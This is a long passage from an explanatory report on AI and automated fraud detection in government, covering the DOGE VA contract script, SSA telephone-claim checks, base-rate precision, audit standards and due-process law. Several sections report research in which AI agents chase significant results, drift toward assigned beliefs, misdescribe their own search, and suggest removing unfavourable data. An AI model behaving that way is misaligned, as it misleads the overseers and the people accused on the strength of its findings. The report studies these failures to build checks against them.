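None of these tools appears to be an agent that explores a database on its own. The tool with the best-documented mistakes is the script that DOGE wrote for the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). It looked for contracts the department could do without, not for fraud, but it made some errors that an auditing agent could also make.

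ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts in 2025. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, finished the first version on his second day at DOGE. The script sent part of each contract to an OpenAI model, which extracted details such as the contract's value. In a second pass, the model classified each contract as "munchable" or not, Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel. The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

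The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, for a total of more than $37 billion, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Counting how often each value occurred would have exposed the problem, because 1,100 unrelated contracts are very unlikely to have the same price. The correct values were available in a public database.

ProPublica's separate analysis of the instructions shows how the mistakes arose. The script gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, partly because Lavingia had to use an older model that the department had already paid for. Some documents were outdated versions of the contracts, and in other cases the model took an irrelevant number from the page.

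One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. The model entered "not found" in every field, then labeled the contract munchable because there was no evidence that it involved essential care. Michigan's unemployment agency had treated unanswered questionnaires in much the same way.

The later corrections to the instructions all dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Correcting only missed cases makes a tool flag more contracts, whether or not it becomes more accurate.

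Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow the script's output. He said department staff had corrected the wrong values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The department said its own experts and senior staff reviewed every decision several times. ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department later cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. The overlap does not show that the script caused those cancellations, since the department ended nearly 600 contracts overall.

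The quality of the human review is also hard to judge. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their response to 255 characters. ProPublica reported that two senators later asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

A current agent could read the whole contract, look up its value and ask staff what a ceiling lift is for. But the instructions did not explain which services the department needed or what a reasonable price was, so even a better model would have had to guess.

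In May 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would use ChatGPT and other AI tools to analyse audit reports from all 50 states. *The Trump administration expands its use of AI* (Swenson, 2026) reports that states, local governments, universities and charities must file such an audit if they spend at least $1 million of federal money a year. Those that fail to file, or do not resolve the problems in their reports, could lose funding. Gustav Chiarello, the official in charge, said nobody had acted on these reports in the past.

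This task suits a language model better than guessing what a database field means, because auditors wrote the reports to explain their findings. Officials can also compare the model's summary with the original. But when Swenson asked about safeguards against mistakes, Chiarello replied that the department was evaluating public reports rather than uncovering new information. That is a weak assurance, since a model can misread a report even if it is public.

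Critics of the administration's wider anti-fraud campaign said it tended to attack first and gather the facts later. The administration had already admitted a major mistake in data it used to help justify a Medicaid fraud investigation in New York. Swenson does not say AI caused the mistake.

The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, which oversaw more than $5 trillion in relief spending, has a tool that works much faster. Federal News Network reports that the committee trained its "fraud prevention engine" on more than 5 million applications for pandemic relief. It can review 20,000 applications a second, or 5 million in about four minutes. The committee has not said in detail what kind of model the engine uses, but its speed and training data suggest a statistical one.

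Ken Dieffenbach, the committee's executive director, told Congress in January 2026 that the engine would have flagged "at least tens of billions of dollars" in fraudulent claims at the start of the pandemic. He described one scheme in which 100 applicants filed 450 applications in 24 states and obtained $2.6 million. Software is well suited to finding links like these, which no single state could see. But his estimate leaves out the honest applicants the engine would also have flagged, and a delayed payment can do serious harm in a pandemic.

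### GAO on data quality and skilled staff

Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, told Congress at the same hearing that AI could help agencies search large volumes of data, but that false positives can delay or deny payments to people who are entitled to them. He warned that with too many false results, an agency could spend more time finding the AI's mistakes than it saved by using AI.

Thomas was mainly concerned about the data. Machine-learning models learn from past cases, so wrong labels in those cases lead to wrong results. To take an extreme example, if Michigan had trained a model on MiDAS's automated fraud findings, the model would have learned to repeat accusations that the agency later mostly reversed. Thomas said agencies need reliable "ground truth", meaning cases in which someone has established what really happened.

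Better training data would not solve the same problem for an AI auditing agent, because its developer has usually trained the language model on other material and the agent first reads the agency's flawed records when it queries them. For an agent, data quality mostly depends on whether the records are accurate and whether someone has explained the fields. Agencies may also be unable to use such a tool on some records. Officials at five agencies told GAO that strict security rules might prevent research with generative AI, which includes language models, in certain areas of their work.

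Thomas also called for a "human in the loop", which GAO defines as the AI only making recommendations and a person making the final decision. He told GovCIO Media & Research, in *AI-Based Tools Help Treasury Fight Fraud, GAO Report Says*, that this person needs to understand both fraud and AI. "We don't want to accuse somebody of fraud who didn't do it," he said.

The U.S. Government Accountability Office has reported gaps in the government's scientific and technical skills for decades. Technology leaders it consulted in 2021 said that federal pay for digital staff was not competitive and that many candidates would not put up with the long hiring process. An agency that buys an auditing agent because it is short of experienced investigators may therefore also lack people who can tell when the agent is wrong.

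## Testing a finding before anyone is accused

An agency can measure how often an AI agent's flags are right even if few of its staff can follow the agent's reasoning. It can put every finding through the same series of checks, and its investigators can examine a random sample of the flagged cases before the agency acts on the rest.

### Why most flags are false when fraud is rare

A test that is right about almost everyone can still flag mostly honest people, because there are so many more of them. Its precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are fraudulent, and on two properties of the test:

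precision = (base rate × share of fraud caught) ÷ (base rate × share of fraud caught + (1 − base rate) × share of honest cases flagged)

Suppose an agency has 10 million records, of which 50,000, or 0.5 percent, are fraudulent. A test that catches 90 percent of the fraudulent records and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest ones will flag 45,000 fraudulent records and 199,000 honest ones. A contractor could truthfully advertise this test as 98 percent accurate, because it classifies that share of all records correctly. But its precision, the share of flagged records that are fraudulent, is 45,000 ÷ 244,000, or 18 percent.

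Suppose a faulty conversion gave 3 percent of the legitimate records a placeholder date that always triggers the test. The test would flag all 298,500 of these records, plus 2 percent of the other legitimate ones.

| | Without the artifact | With the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent records flagged | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Honest records flagged | 199,000 | 491,530 |
| Precision | 18% | 8% |

Removing this one artifact would more than double the precision, whereas catching every fraudster instead would raise it only from 8.4 to 9.2 percent.

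Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which the agency rarely knows. Without the artifact, the same test has a precision of 4 percent if 0.1 percent of the records are fraudulent, and 70 percent if 5 percent are. The agency can estimate precision with the formula, but can measure it only by investigating real cases.

### The fraud checks on telephone claims

Officials can badly misjudge how common fraud is by reversing a percentage. In March 2025, Aram Moghaddassi, a DOGE engineer, said on Fox News that 40 percent of calls to the Social Security Administration (SSA) about changing direct-deposit details came from fraudsters. According to Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025), the agency's real figure was that 40 percent of direct-deposit fraud involved a phone call.

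Suppose that in one year fraudsters redirect 1,000 payments, 400 of them by telephone, and the agency takes a million calls about bank details. Then 40 percent of the fraud involves a call, but only 0.04 percent of the calls are fraudulent.

That month, SSA announced that people could no longer claim benefits by telephone. It backed down after protests, and on 14 April it began taking every kind of claim by telephone, with new anti-fraud checks (Social Security Administration, 2025). Staff had to hold claims for up to three business days while software checked callers' identities and looked for signs of fraud. Anyone the software flagged had to prove their identity at an office. The agency expected that the software might flag 70,000 of 4.5 million telephone claims a year, or 1.6 percent, according to The Signal's *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing* (2025).

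In about the first month, the agency received more than 110,000 claims by telephone and flagged less than 1 percent of them. Internal documents that Nextgov/FCW obtained listed two claims with a high probability of fraud. In a 9 May memo later released under freedom-of-information law, Stephen Evangelista, the deputy commissioner for operations, wrote that there were none (Social Security Administration, 2025). Neither figure counts confirmed fraud. If the software flagged 1,000 claims and both suspicious ones were fraudulent, its precision was 0.2 percent.

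Evangelista also wrote that the hold had cut field offices' ability to process telephone retirement claims on time by 25 percent. He did not say how much longer the claims took. For every claim the software flagged, at least 99 others had been subject to the hold.

The hold was only one cause of the agency's growing backlog. AARP's *Social Security Drops 3-Day Hold on Benefit Claims by Phone* reports that pending claims for retirement and survivors' benefits and Medicare rose from about 364,000 in September 2024 to 597,000 in April 2025. Over the same period, more people reached retirement age and the agency lost staff. The hold ended on 17 May, but the agency kept screening all telephone claims.

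These figures do not show that telephone fraud is very rare. A well-prepared impostor might pass the checks, and the publicity may have deterred others. The agency did not report investigating a sample of unflagged claims, which could have revealed what the software missed.

SSA made a bolder claim about separate checks on changes to bank details. In four weeks, these flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers because a caller had failed a security measure. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that up to 72 percent of the people concerned had not tried again, and called this "a strong indicator" that many attempts were not legitimate (*SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud*, 2025). Fraudsters would probably give up, but so might an 80-year-old who could not get an online code. The agency could have telephoned a few hundred account holders to ask whether they had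 made the request.

### Patterns that arise by chance

An agent that runs hundreds of queries will find striking patterns even in honest records. Suppose a benefits agency has 3,000 local offices with 100 honest claimants each, and 2 percent of claims look odd for harmless reasons. The average office has two odd claims, but by chance alone about three offices will have eight or more. An agent could truthfully report that these offices have at least four times the normal rate of suspicious claims. A reader who does not know that the agent searched 3,000 offices may suspect a criminal ring.

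Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how readily AI agents report chance results. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any of 18 outcomes, such as earnings and debt six or twelve months later, and asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". An analyst who chose one outcome in advance would get a statistically significant result about 5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54 percent of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88 percent. The highest rate among the four agents was 98 percent.

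Picking the best of 18 unrelated outcomes would produce a significant result about 60 percent of the time. The agents could also choose which participants to include and which statistical model to use, which gave them more chances to find one. Some tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they had already let the data guide their choice of analyses.

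To correct for this, the researchers rerun the agent from the start on many random subsamples of the data. They divide how often it chooses the same analysis when the subsample makes the result look strong by how often it chooses that analysis overall. They then multiply the original p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect, by this ratio. In one application, to data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant as it was overall. A ratio of that size would raise a p-value of 0.03 to about 0.07, which is above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance.

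In simulations, this correction lowered the rate of false findings to nearly 5 percent. But it corrects only for selection and luck. If 540 pensioners share a placeholder birth date, a random tenth of the register will contain about 54 of them, and the agent may misread them the same way every time, so someone has to examine the data to find such an artifact.

### Six checks on the data

The checks that take the least work come first, and the later ones depend on them. For example, an auditor needs to know what the payment codes mean before joining a list of people to their payments.

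| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the documentation of every field the query uses | Fields whose meaning differs from their name or has changed | Mistakes in the documentation and habits that nobody wrote down |
| 2. Count how often each value occurs | Placeholders, default values and faulty batches | Wrong values that look ordinary |
| 3. Compare the results with known totals | Incomplete extracts, double counting and impossible claims | Errors that are small or cancel out |
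| 4. Join the records to actual payments | People on file who receive nothing | Whether the payments that remain are wrong |
| 5. List innocent explanations and test each one | Artifacts that someone thought of | Artifacts that nobody thought of or that the records cannot reveal |
| 6. Have someone else repeat the analysis independently | Coding mistakes and convenient choices | Faults in the data and assumptions that both analysts share |

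GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), a guide for government auditors, suggests questions for the first check. Auditors can ask the people who run the database whether definitions or data-entry instructions have changed, whether there are purposes for which nobody should use the data, and whether staff modify any values to protect confidentiality or for other reasons. Michigan could have answered the last question by explaining that it gave known fraudulent claims very old birth dates. An agent can draft such questions but should not guess the answers. GAO also warns that officials' answers may be biased, so auditors should compare them with the data.

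In the second check, the auditor should also count combinations of values, such as birth date by office and year of entry. A date that is common everywhere may be a national default, while one common in a single office may reflect local habit or fraud.

For the third, GAO recommends comparing the number of records received with the agency's own total and asking for the code that produced the extract. These checks could have exposed the filter that made the 2015 Social Security audit count too few people. Known totals can also show that a claim is impossible, such as when an agent reports more dead pensioners than the agency has pensioners.

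The fourth check reduced Social Security's 18.9 million records to 44,000 people with current payments. But a careless join can introduce new errors. If a pensioner has three addresses on file and the agent joins payments to addresses, a single payment of 600 appears three times and looks like a fraudulent duplicate. GAO advises checking whether each record matches one record in the other table or several, and whether the linking fields have the same format, since 00412 in one table may not match 412 in the other.

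The fifth check takes the most thought. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that data-analysis agents can produce publishable claims faster than scientists can verify them. An agent can try many models, but it has no access to the experiments that might prove a claim false, so it mostly rearranges hypotheses that the existing data seem to support. In a fraud audit, the equivalent of such an experiment is to write down what each explanation predicts and then check those predictions. The table lists the predictions for pension payments dated after a recorded death.

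| Explanation | What the records should show if it is true |
|---|---|
| The death report belongs to someone else | The name or birth date in the report differs from the pensioner's |
| The bank returned the money | A negative entry follows each payment |
| The agency learned of the death late | Payments stop soon after the report arrived |
| The payment is a lawful one to a widow | The payment code or the payee's name changes after the death |
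| Someone is taking the money | Payments continue and somebody withdraws them |

The agency's own records are enough to test the first four explanations, but only the bank's records can show whether anyone withdrew the money. If nobody can test an explanation, the agent should report it as unresolved rather than drop it.

For the sixth check, a second analyst or agent should receive the question and the data, but not the first agent's query or conclusion. Only reading the first agent's report is a much weaker check. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about four disputed scientific questions, such as whether coffee is good for health. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report. The two sides tended to reach different and often opposite conclusions from the same data. An AI reviewer still found no major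 errors in 86 percent of the reports, and a majority of a three-person expert panel approved 31 of the 40 reports it read.

At first, the two sides got nearly identical results. They diverged as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when it chose which result to report. No one had told the agents to reach a particular answer. An agent that believes a register is full of fraud might drift toward finding it in the same way, and someone reviewing its final report would probably not notice.

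Miao and colleagues propose running many agents to see how a reported result compares with the range of results that reasonable analysts might have reached. One of their runs took 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so 50 would cost an agency less than $100. If most of the agents found between 15 and 60 suspicious pensions, a report of 600 would need explaining. But if all 50 agents assumed that payment code R meant "regular", their agreement would not be evidence that the result was right.

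### Investigating a random sample

A finding that survives these checks is still a list of flags. To estimate its precision, the agency can draw a random sample and find out what happened in each case. Suppose it draws 400 of the 244,000 flags in the first example, and investigators confirm fraud in 80. The estimated precision is 20 percent, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 400) = 0.039

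or about 4 percentage points either way. Ranges calculated like this contain the true value about 95 percent of the time. The margin hardly depends on the total number of flags, so 400 cases would be nearly as informative about 2 million flags. To halve the margin, the agency would have to investigate four times as many cases.

The formula doesn't work if investigators confirm no fraud, because it then gives a margin of zero. An agency that confirms none in 300 random cases can still conclude that the precision is probably below 1 percent, because if it were 1 percent, the chance of finding no fraud would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. For other sample sizes, the equivalent limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

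Michigan could have discovered how unreliable its automated fraud findings were by checking a small sample before imposing penalties. Its agency later reversed 93 percent of the first findings it reviewed. At that rate, investigators checking 300 cases would have confirmed about 21.

The sample must be random. If staff choose the cases with the highest scores, the estimate will probably be too high. Dropping people who don't reply also removes cases that may differ from the rest. The results should list unresolved cases separately. If investigators confirm 80 of the 400, clear 270 and cannot settle 50, the share of fraud in the sample is between 20 and 32.5 percent.

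Sampling can't easily show how much fraud the test missed. In the example, 5,000 fraudulent records remain among almost 9.8 million unflagged ones, or about one in 2,000. A random sample of 400 would probably contain none. The agency would need a far larger sample, or another source of known frauds to compare with its flags.

### Who confirms a case, and from what evidence

The people who confirm the cases should know the benefit programme, should not have designed the query, and should have no target for how much fraud they find. They also need evidence from outside the database that produced the flag, such as a death certificate, bank records or payslips for the weeks in question.

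Investigators should decide separately whether a payment was wrong and whether the person deceived the agency to get it. When they measure the precision of a fraud test, they should count a case as fraud only if they confirm both. Ideally, two people judge each case without seeing each other's answers. The human reviewers in the study by Miao and colleagues all had doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field, yet they agreed only modestly on which analyses had major errors.

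US government auditors already have rules about evidence in GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), which auditors call the Yellow Book. The current revision applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

GAO's *Requirements*, the part of the standards that deals with evidence, calls for evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. "Sufficient" means there is enough of it, and auditors need more when the risk is greater. "Appropriate" means it is relevant, valid and reliable, and a large volume of evidence does not make up for a lack of these qualities. Twelve million records with blank death fields are therefore no better evidence of payments to the dead than one such record. The standards generally rank original documents above copies, direct inspection above indirect accounts, and an unbiased third party above someone with a stake in the result.

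A full audit finding has up to four elements: what should be true, what is true, why they differ, and what results from the difference. An AI agent that reports thousands of pensioners over 110 has supplied only the second. Investigators still have to establish the cause, which might be a placeholder date or fraud.

GAO's data guide also lets auditors conclude that data are "of undetermined reliability", for instance when they cannot get the original files or documents. The auditors should then tell whoever requested the audit that they could not find reliable enough data. An agency can explicitly give an AI agent the same option, since models often continue an analysis after the data fail a check.

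The Yellow Book was written for audits, and an agency that uses an AI agent to search its own payment files may not consider the search an audit. It could still adopt the same standard. But the rules would not catch every mistake. The 2015 Social Security count was wrong even though auditors work under these rules.

### Keeping a record of every query

Under GAO's *Audit Documentation* rules, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to an audit must be able to understand from the file what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and how they reached their conclusions. A supervisor must also review the evidence before the report comes out.

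An AI agent's final report rarely meets this standard. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a typical system keeps no record of the comparisons an agent made and discarded. A fraud audit's log should contain the exact instructions, the model's version, a dated copy or identifier of the data, and every query with its result, including those that found nothing. Another auditor could then rerun the queries, and a reader could see that the three suspicious offices came from a search of 3,000.

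The log should record what the agent did, because the agent's own description of its work may be unreliable. Gunsilius and colleagues report that GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its search in the immigration analysis but still favoured significant results.

People can also push an agent towards the answer they want. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that helped staff compare two versions of a product. The staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent suggested ways to get them, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. The organisation now audits completed sessions for searches across many measures or time periods, and for cases where someone excluded data after seeing the results. A fraud team could check its logs for the same signs.

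### Testing the agent on planted records

An agency can also test an agent before giving it a real audit. One way is to follow the experiment by Gu and colleagues in which o4-mini struggled with damaged tables. The researchers knew the right answers because the programs that added the artifacts also produced a correctly repaired version of each table.

A benefits agency could test its audit on invented registers containing missing death dates, placeholders and changed codes alongside frauds modelled on proven cases. Gu and colleagues planted only one kind of artifact at a time and left out problems with several reasonable solutions. Old registers have many kinds of artifact at once, so the agency's test should mix them. It should also include some registers with no fraud, to measure how often the agency wrongly reports it.

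The documentation has to match the altered data. When Gunsilius and colleagues first ran agents on subsamples, the figures in the codebook no longer matched the data, and the agents spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two. The researchers then updated the codebook for each run.

The agent's precision can be much higher in such a test than in real work if fraud is more common in the test than in the real records. Suppose the test contains 200 frauds and 1,000 honest records, and the agent flags 180 of the frauds and 20 of the honest records. Its precision is 90 percent. Its detection and error rates are 90 and 2 percent, the same as in the first example. At those rates, its precision would be 18 percent in a register where 0.5 percent of records are fraudulent. Real records may also contain artifacts that nobody thought to plant, which would lower precision further. The agency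 should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions, and still investigate a sample of real flags.

### The cost of waiting

A fair objection to such checks is that real fraud continues while an agency investigates. If the payment on each flagged record in the first example is 600 a month, a month's delay lets the 45,000 flagged fraudsters take another 27 million. But immediately stopping every flagged payment would withhold 119 million a month from 199,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

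Thomas told Congress that preventing fraud is generally more cost-efficient than paying first and trying to recover the money afterwards. He cited the Treasury's Do Not Pay system, whose first year of access to Social Security's full death data had reported net benefits of $109 million. This is a good argument for acting quickly on an established match, whose precision an agency can measure once and then monitor, but a weaker one for acting on a pattern that an agent has just found.

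The checks need not take long. An agent can run most of the queries for the first five checks in a day, although the people who run the database may take longer to answer questions. If each sampled case takes five hours, 25 investigators can finish 400 in about two weeks. At five hours each, investigating all 244,000 flags would take one person nearly 700 years, and more than four fifths of that time would be spent investigating honest people.

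The sample can also help investigators catch fraudsters sooner. They can pursue the 80 confirmed cases at once, and the other results may show where to look next. Suppose that in 100 of the sampled cases, someone changed the bank account shortly after the pensioner's recorded death. If 60 of the 80 confirmed cases are in that group, precision is about 60 percent there and 7 percent in the other 300 cases. The agency can start with the first group and improve the query for the rest.

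The objection is strongest in an emergency programme, where criminals may take the money and disappear within days. The agency should test its screening on old claims before it accepts applications. It can then delay only the claims that the screening flags, instead of holding every claim, as SSA did with telephone claims.

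## Legal and human checks between a finding and a penalty

An agency that has measured the precision of its flags still has to decide what to do about them. It can correct a date, write to the person, stop a pension or refer the case to prosecutors. If only one flag in five is right, a flag may justify a letter but not a prosecution.

### A ladder of actions

The more harm an action can do, and the harder it is to undo, the better the evidence for it should be.

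| Action | Harm if the agency is wrong | Can the agency undo it? | Evidence it should have first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a record | Usually none | Yes, if it keeps the old entry | A document or source independent of the flag |
| Ask the person a question | Worry and some paperwork | Mostly | A flag that has survived checks of the data |
| Hold a new payment for a few days | A late bill | Yes, by paying | A warning sign in that payment, such as a bank account changed the day before |
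| Suspend a regular benefit | Missed rent, borrowing, lost medical cover | Partly | Facts confirmed outside the database, and a chance for the person to reply |
| Demand repayment | Years of debt, seized wages | Partly, with refunds | Proof of the amount for each week or month |
| Allege fraud | Penalties, a lasting record, prosecution | Hardly | Proof of what this person knew, weighed by an official |

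The amount of evidence an action needs depends on its effects. Marking a pensioner as dead is formally a correction to a record, but it stops her pension and health insurance, so it needs at least as much evidence as a suspension of benefits.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the requirements rise. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss that the agency prevents by acting, and *H* the harm to an honest person. On average, acting does more good than harm if

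p × L > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H ÷ (H + L)

Suppose a new payment is worth 600 and holding it for three days costs an honest claimant 20 in late fees. The hold is worthwhile if *p*, the probability that a flagged claimant is a fraudster, is above 20 ÷ 620, or about 3 percent. Suspending the benefit for two months saves 1,200 if the claimant is a fraudster. If it costs an honest claimant 1,800 on average, counting loans, fees and the risk of eviction, *p* has to be above 60 percent for the suspension to be worthwhile. A test with a precision of 18 percent would therefore justify the short hold but not the suspension.

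The values of *H* are guesses, and an agency that bears none of the harm may guess too low. The formula also cannot justify accusing a particular person, because precision is only the share of people on a list who committed fraud. If that share is 90 percent, one in ten people on the list is honest, and the percentage does not help an official tell which ones.

### Due process and matched records in the United States

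In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out how courts decide what procedure the Constitution requires before the government takes away someone's benefit. Courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to lead to a mistake, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire. The Court ruled that he was entitled to a hearing only after the benefits stopped, because doctors' reports were fairly reliable evidence, he could reply in writing, and he would receive back pay if he won. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because people on welfare have nothing else to live on. Justice William Brennan dissented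 in Eldridge's case, pointing out that the family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession.

An undocumented field in an old database is much weaker evidence than a specialist's report, and calling an employer costs much less than holding a hearing. The test therefore favours checking a data match before stopping a benefit. But because the test involves balancing these factors, officials often cannot predict what a court will require.

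Congress wrote more specific rules for data matching in a 1988 law, described in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022). Matching projects had multiplied after 1977, when the federal government compared its payroll with welfare records to find employees who were receiving improper payments. Under the law, before an agency cuts, suspends or finally denies a federal benefit because of a match, it must independently verify the information, tell the person what it found and allow time to contest it. The person has 30 days unless the programme has its own deadline.

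The 1988 text of the law told agencies to confirm, where relevant, how much income was involved, whether the person actually had access to it, and in which period. An Australian official who followed the instruction to confirm the period could not have relied on averaged income. A House committee later wrote in a report on the law that agencies should not presume information is correct just because it came from a computer.

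Since 1990, a board inside the agency has been able to waive verification if the information is limited to the person's identity and the benefits another agency paid, and the board has a "high degree of confidence" that it is accurate. In 1991, OMB proposed guidance on what that phrase means, but Ortiz found no final version. The Social Security Administration's staff manual, SSA (1997), has the same exception.

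The matching law's exemptions matter more for AI audits. The law, as published by the Department of Justice, exempts matches in which an agency uses only its own records, unless the agency intends to act against federal employees. An AI agent that compared Social Security's file of numbers with its payment files would meet that condition, so the matching law would not require anyone to verify the result. The Constitution and the programme's own rules would still apply.

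The law also exempts many tax matches. According to the Department of Justice, it exempts some matches made to gather evidence against a named person already under investigation. Ortiz lists further exceptions for certain work by inspectors general on fraud, waste and abuse. The law covers only citizens and permanent residents, and it does not apply to comparisons done by hand or with private companies' data. It also does not cover a state that compares its own unemployment claims with employers' wage reports, as Michigan did, because no federal records are involved.

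The law normally requires agencies to sign a detailed matching agreement before they match records, but the government has recently relaxed this requirement for Do Not Pay, the Treasury's payment-checking system. Vought's *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (2025) set out a four-year waiver, which the Treasury secretary authorised on 3 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). NACo's *Treasury publishes new Do Not Pay matching program notice* reports that in May 2026 the Treasury announced it would match records from about 40 of its programmes under a notice that runs until September 2029.

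Under the waiver, agencies must still verify a match and notify the person. They must also sign a shorter data-sharing agreement that describes how they will verify results, and publish a notice for public comment. The waiver therefore mainly reduces paperwork before a match. But it could weaken the checks in practice, since Vought acknowledged that matching agreements help ensure due process and good information.

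### Michigan's ban and the federal rules on AI

Michigan's law goes further than the federal one because it covers accusations of fraud, not only payments. After the MiDAS affair, the Michigan Legislature passed *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016), which bars the unemployment agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was wilful or intentional.

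The law also bars the agency from reducing benefits by spreading quarterly wages over the weeks, which was the faulty calculation. For benefit years from May 2017, the agency must have the employer's weekly wage figures before it can establish fraud based on undeclared earnings. This is a stronger protection than the requirement for human review, because it is much easier to check whether a file contains weekly figures than whether an employee really thought about a case.

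The legislature kept the harsh penalties. The agency can still demand repayment of a fraudulent payment of $500 or more, plus a penalty of four times that amount. It must waive an overpayment caused by its own clerical error, but not any amount the person has already repaid, so someone who repays promptly loses money they would have kept by waiting.

Federal agencies have had separate rules for managing AI risks since March 2024, when Biden was president. The current version, issued by OMB in April 2025, keeps many of them. It applies to "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people. It presumes that detecting fraud in government services and deciding penalties in benefit programmes are high-impact. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess the quality of its data, and have someone outside the development team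 review that assessment. They must also train staff and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies that don't meet these requirements must stop using the AI.

The rules exclude software that only follows instructions written by people, so they would not have covered MiDAS or Robodebt. The rules would normally cover an AI auditing agent, but an official may decide in writing that a particular use is not high-impact, for instance because a flag only prompts staff to look at a file. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements, and small pilot projects are exempt.

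Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop asked 28 of them about compliance for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses and withdrawn four others. The Energy Department had reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The State Department had two high-impact uses with no information about an appeal process.

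The Department of Health and Human Services was among the agencies that had not published an updated list. The following month, it announced that it would analyse state audits with ChatGPT. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses. It had used a statistical model to rate pandemic loans for fraud risk in 2020, though it may no longer use that tool.

### European limits on automated decisions

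Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A national law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards.

Because of the word "solely", an agency could avoid the rule by having an official approve whatever the computer proposes. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that officials almost always follow might count as an automated decision, although the case was not about benefits.

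A Dutch system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) let the government combine records from several public bodies and produce reports on people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

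The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate purpose. But the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people concerned could check how the system reached its results. The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under the GDPR, but it held that such a report significantly affected a person's private life even though it was not a penalty. The ruling subjects a flag to legal limits before anyone acts on it.

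The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. An authority using such a system will have to assign trained people who can override it, tell those affected that AI is helping to decide about them, and assess the effects on their fundamental rights. The Act also warns against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output.

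Authorities were to meet these duties from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also reports that high-risk AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. Like the American rules, the Act does not cover software that follows only rules written by people, though the GDPR covers such software if it makes the decision alone.

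### What Australia has enacted since Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations about automation. In recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. It also said that people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. In recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

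The government accepted both in November 2023, but only as measures to *consider*, as iTnews reported in *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025 and published the results in August 2025 in the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 it announced that the Attorney-General would lead the development of a framework, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026).

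On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), which proposes public information about where the government uses automation, human oversight of high-risk decisions and a fast right to review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* describes it as an attempt to carry out both recommendations. The government was unlikely to support the bill while working on its own plan, according to a news report reproduced in Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026). So three years after the Royal Commission reported, parliament had not legislated for either the framework or the audit body.

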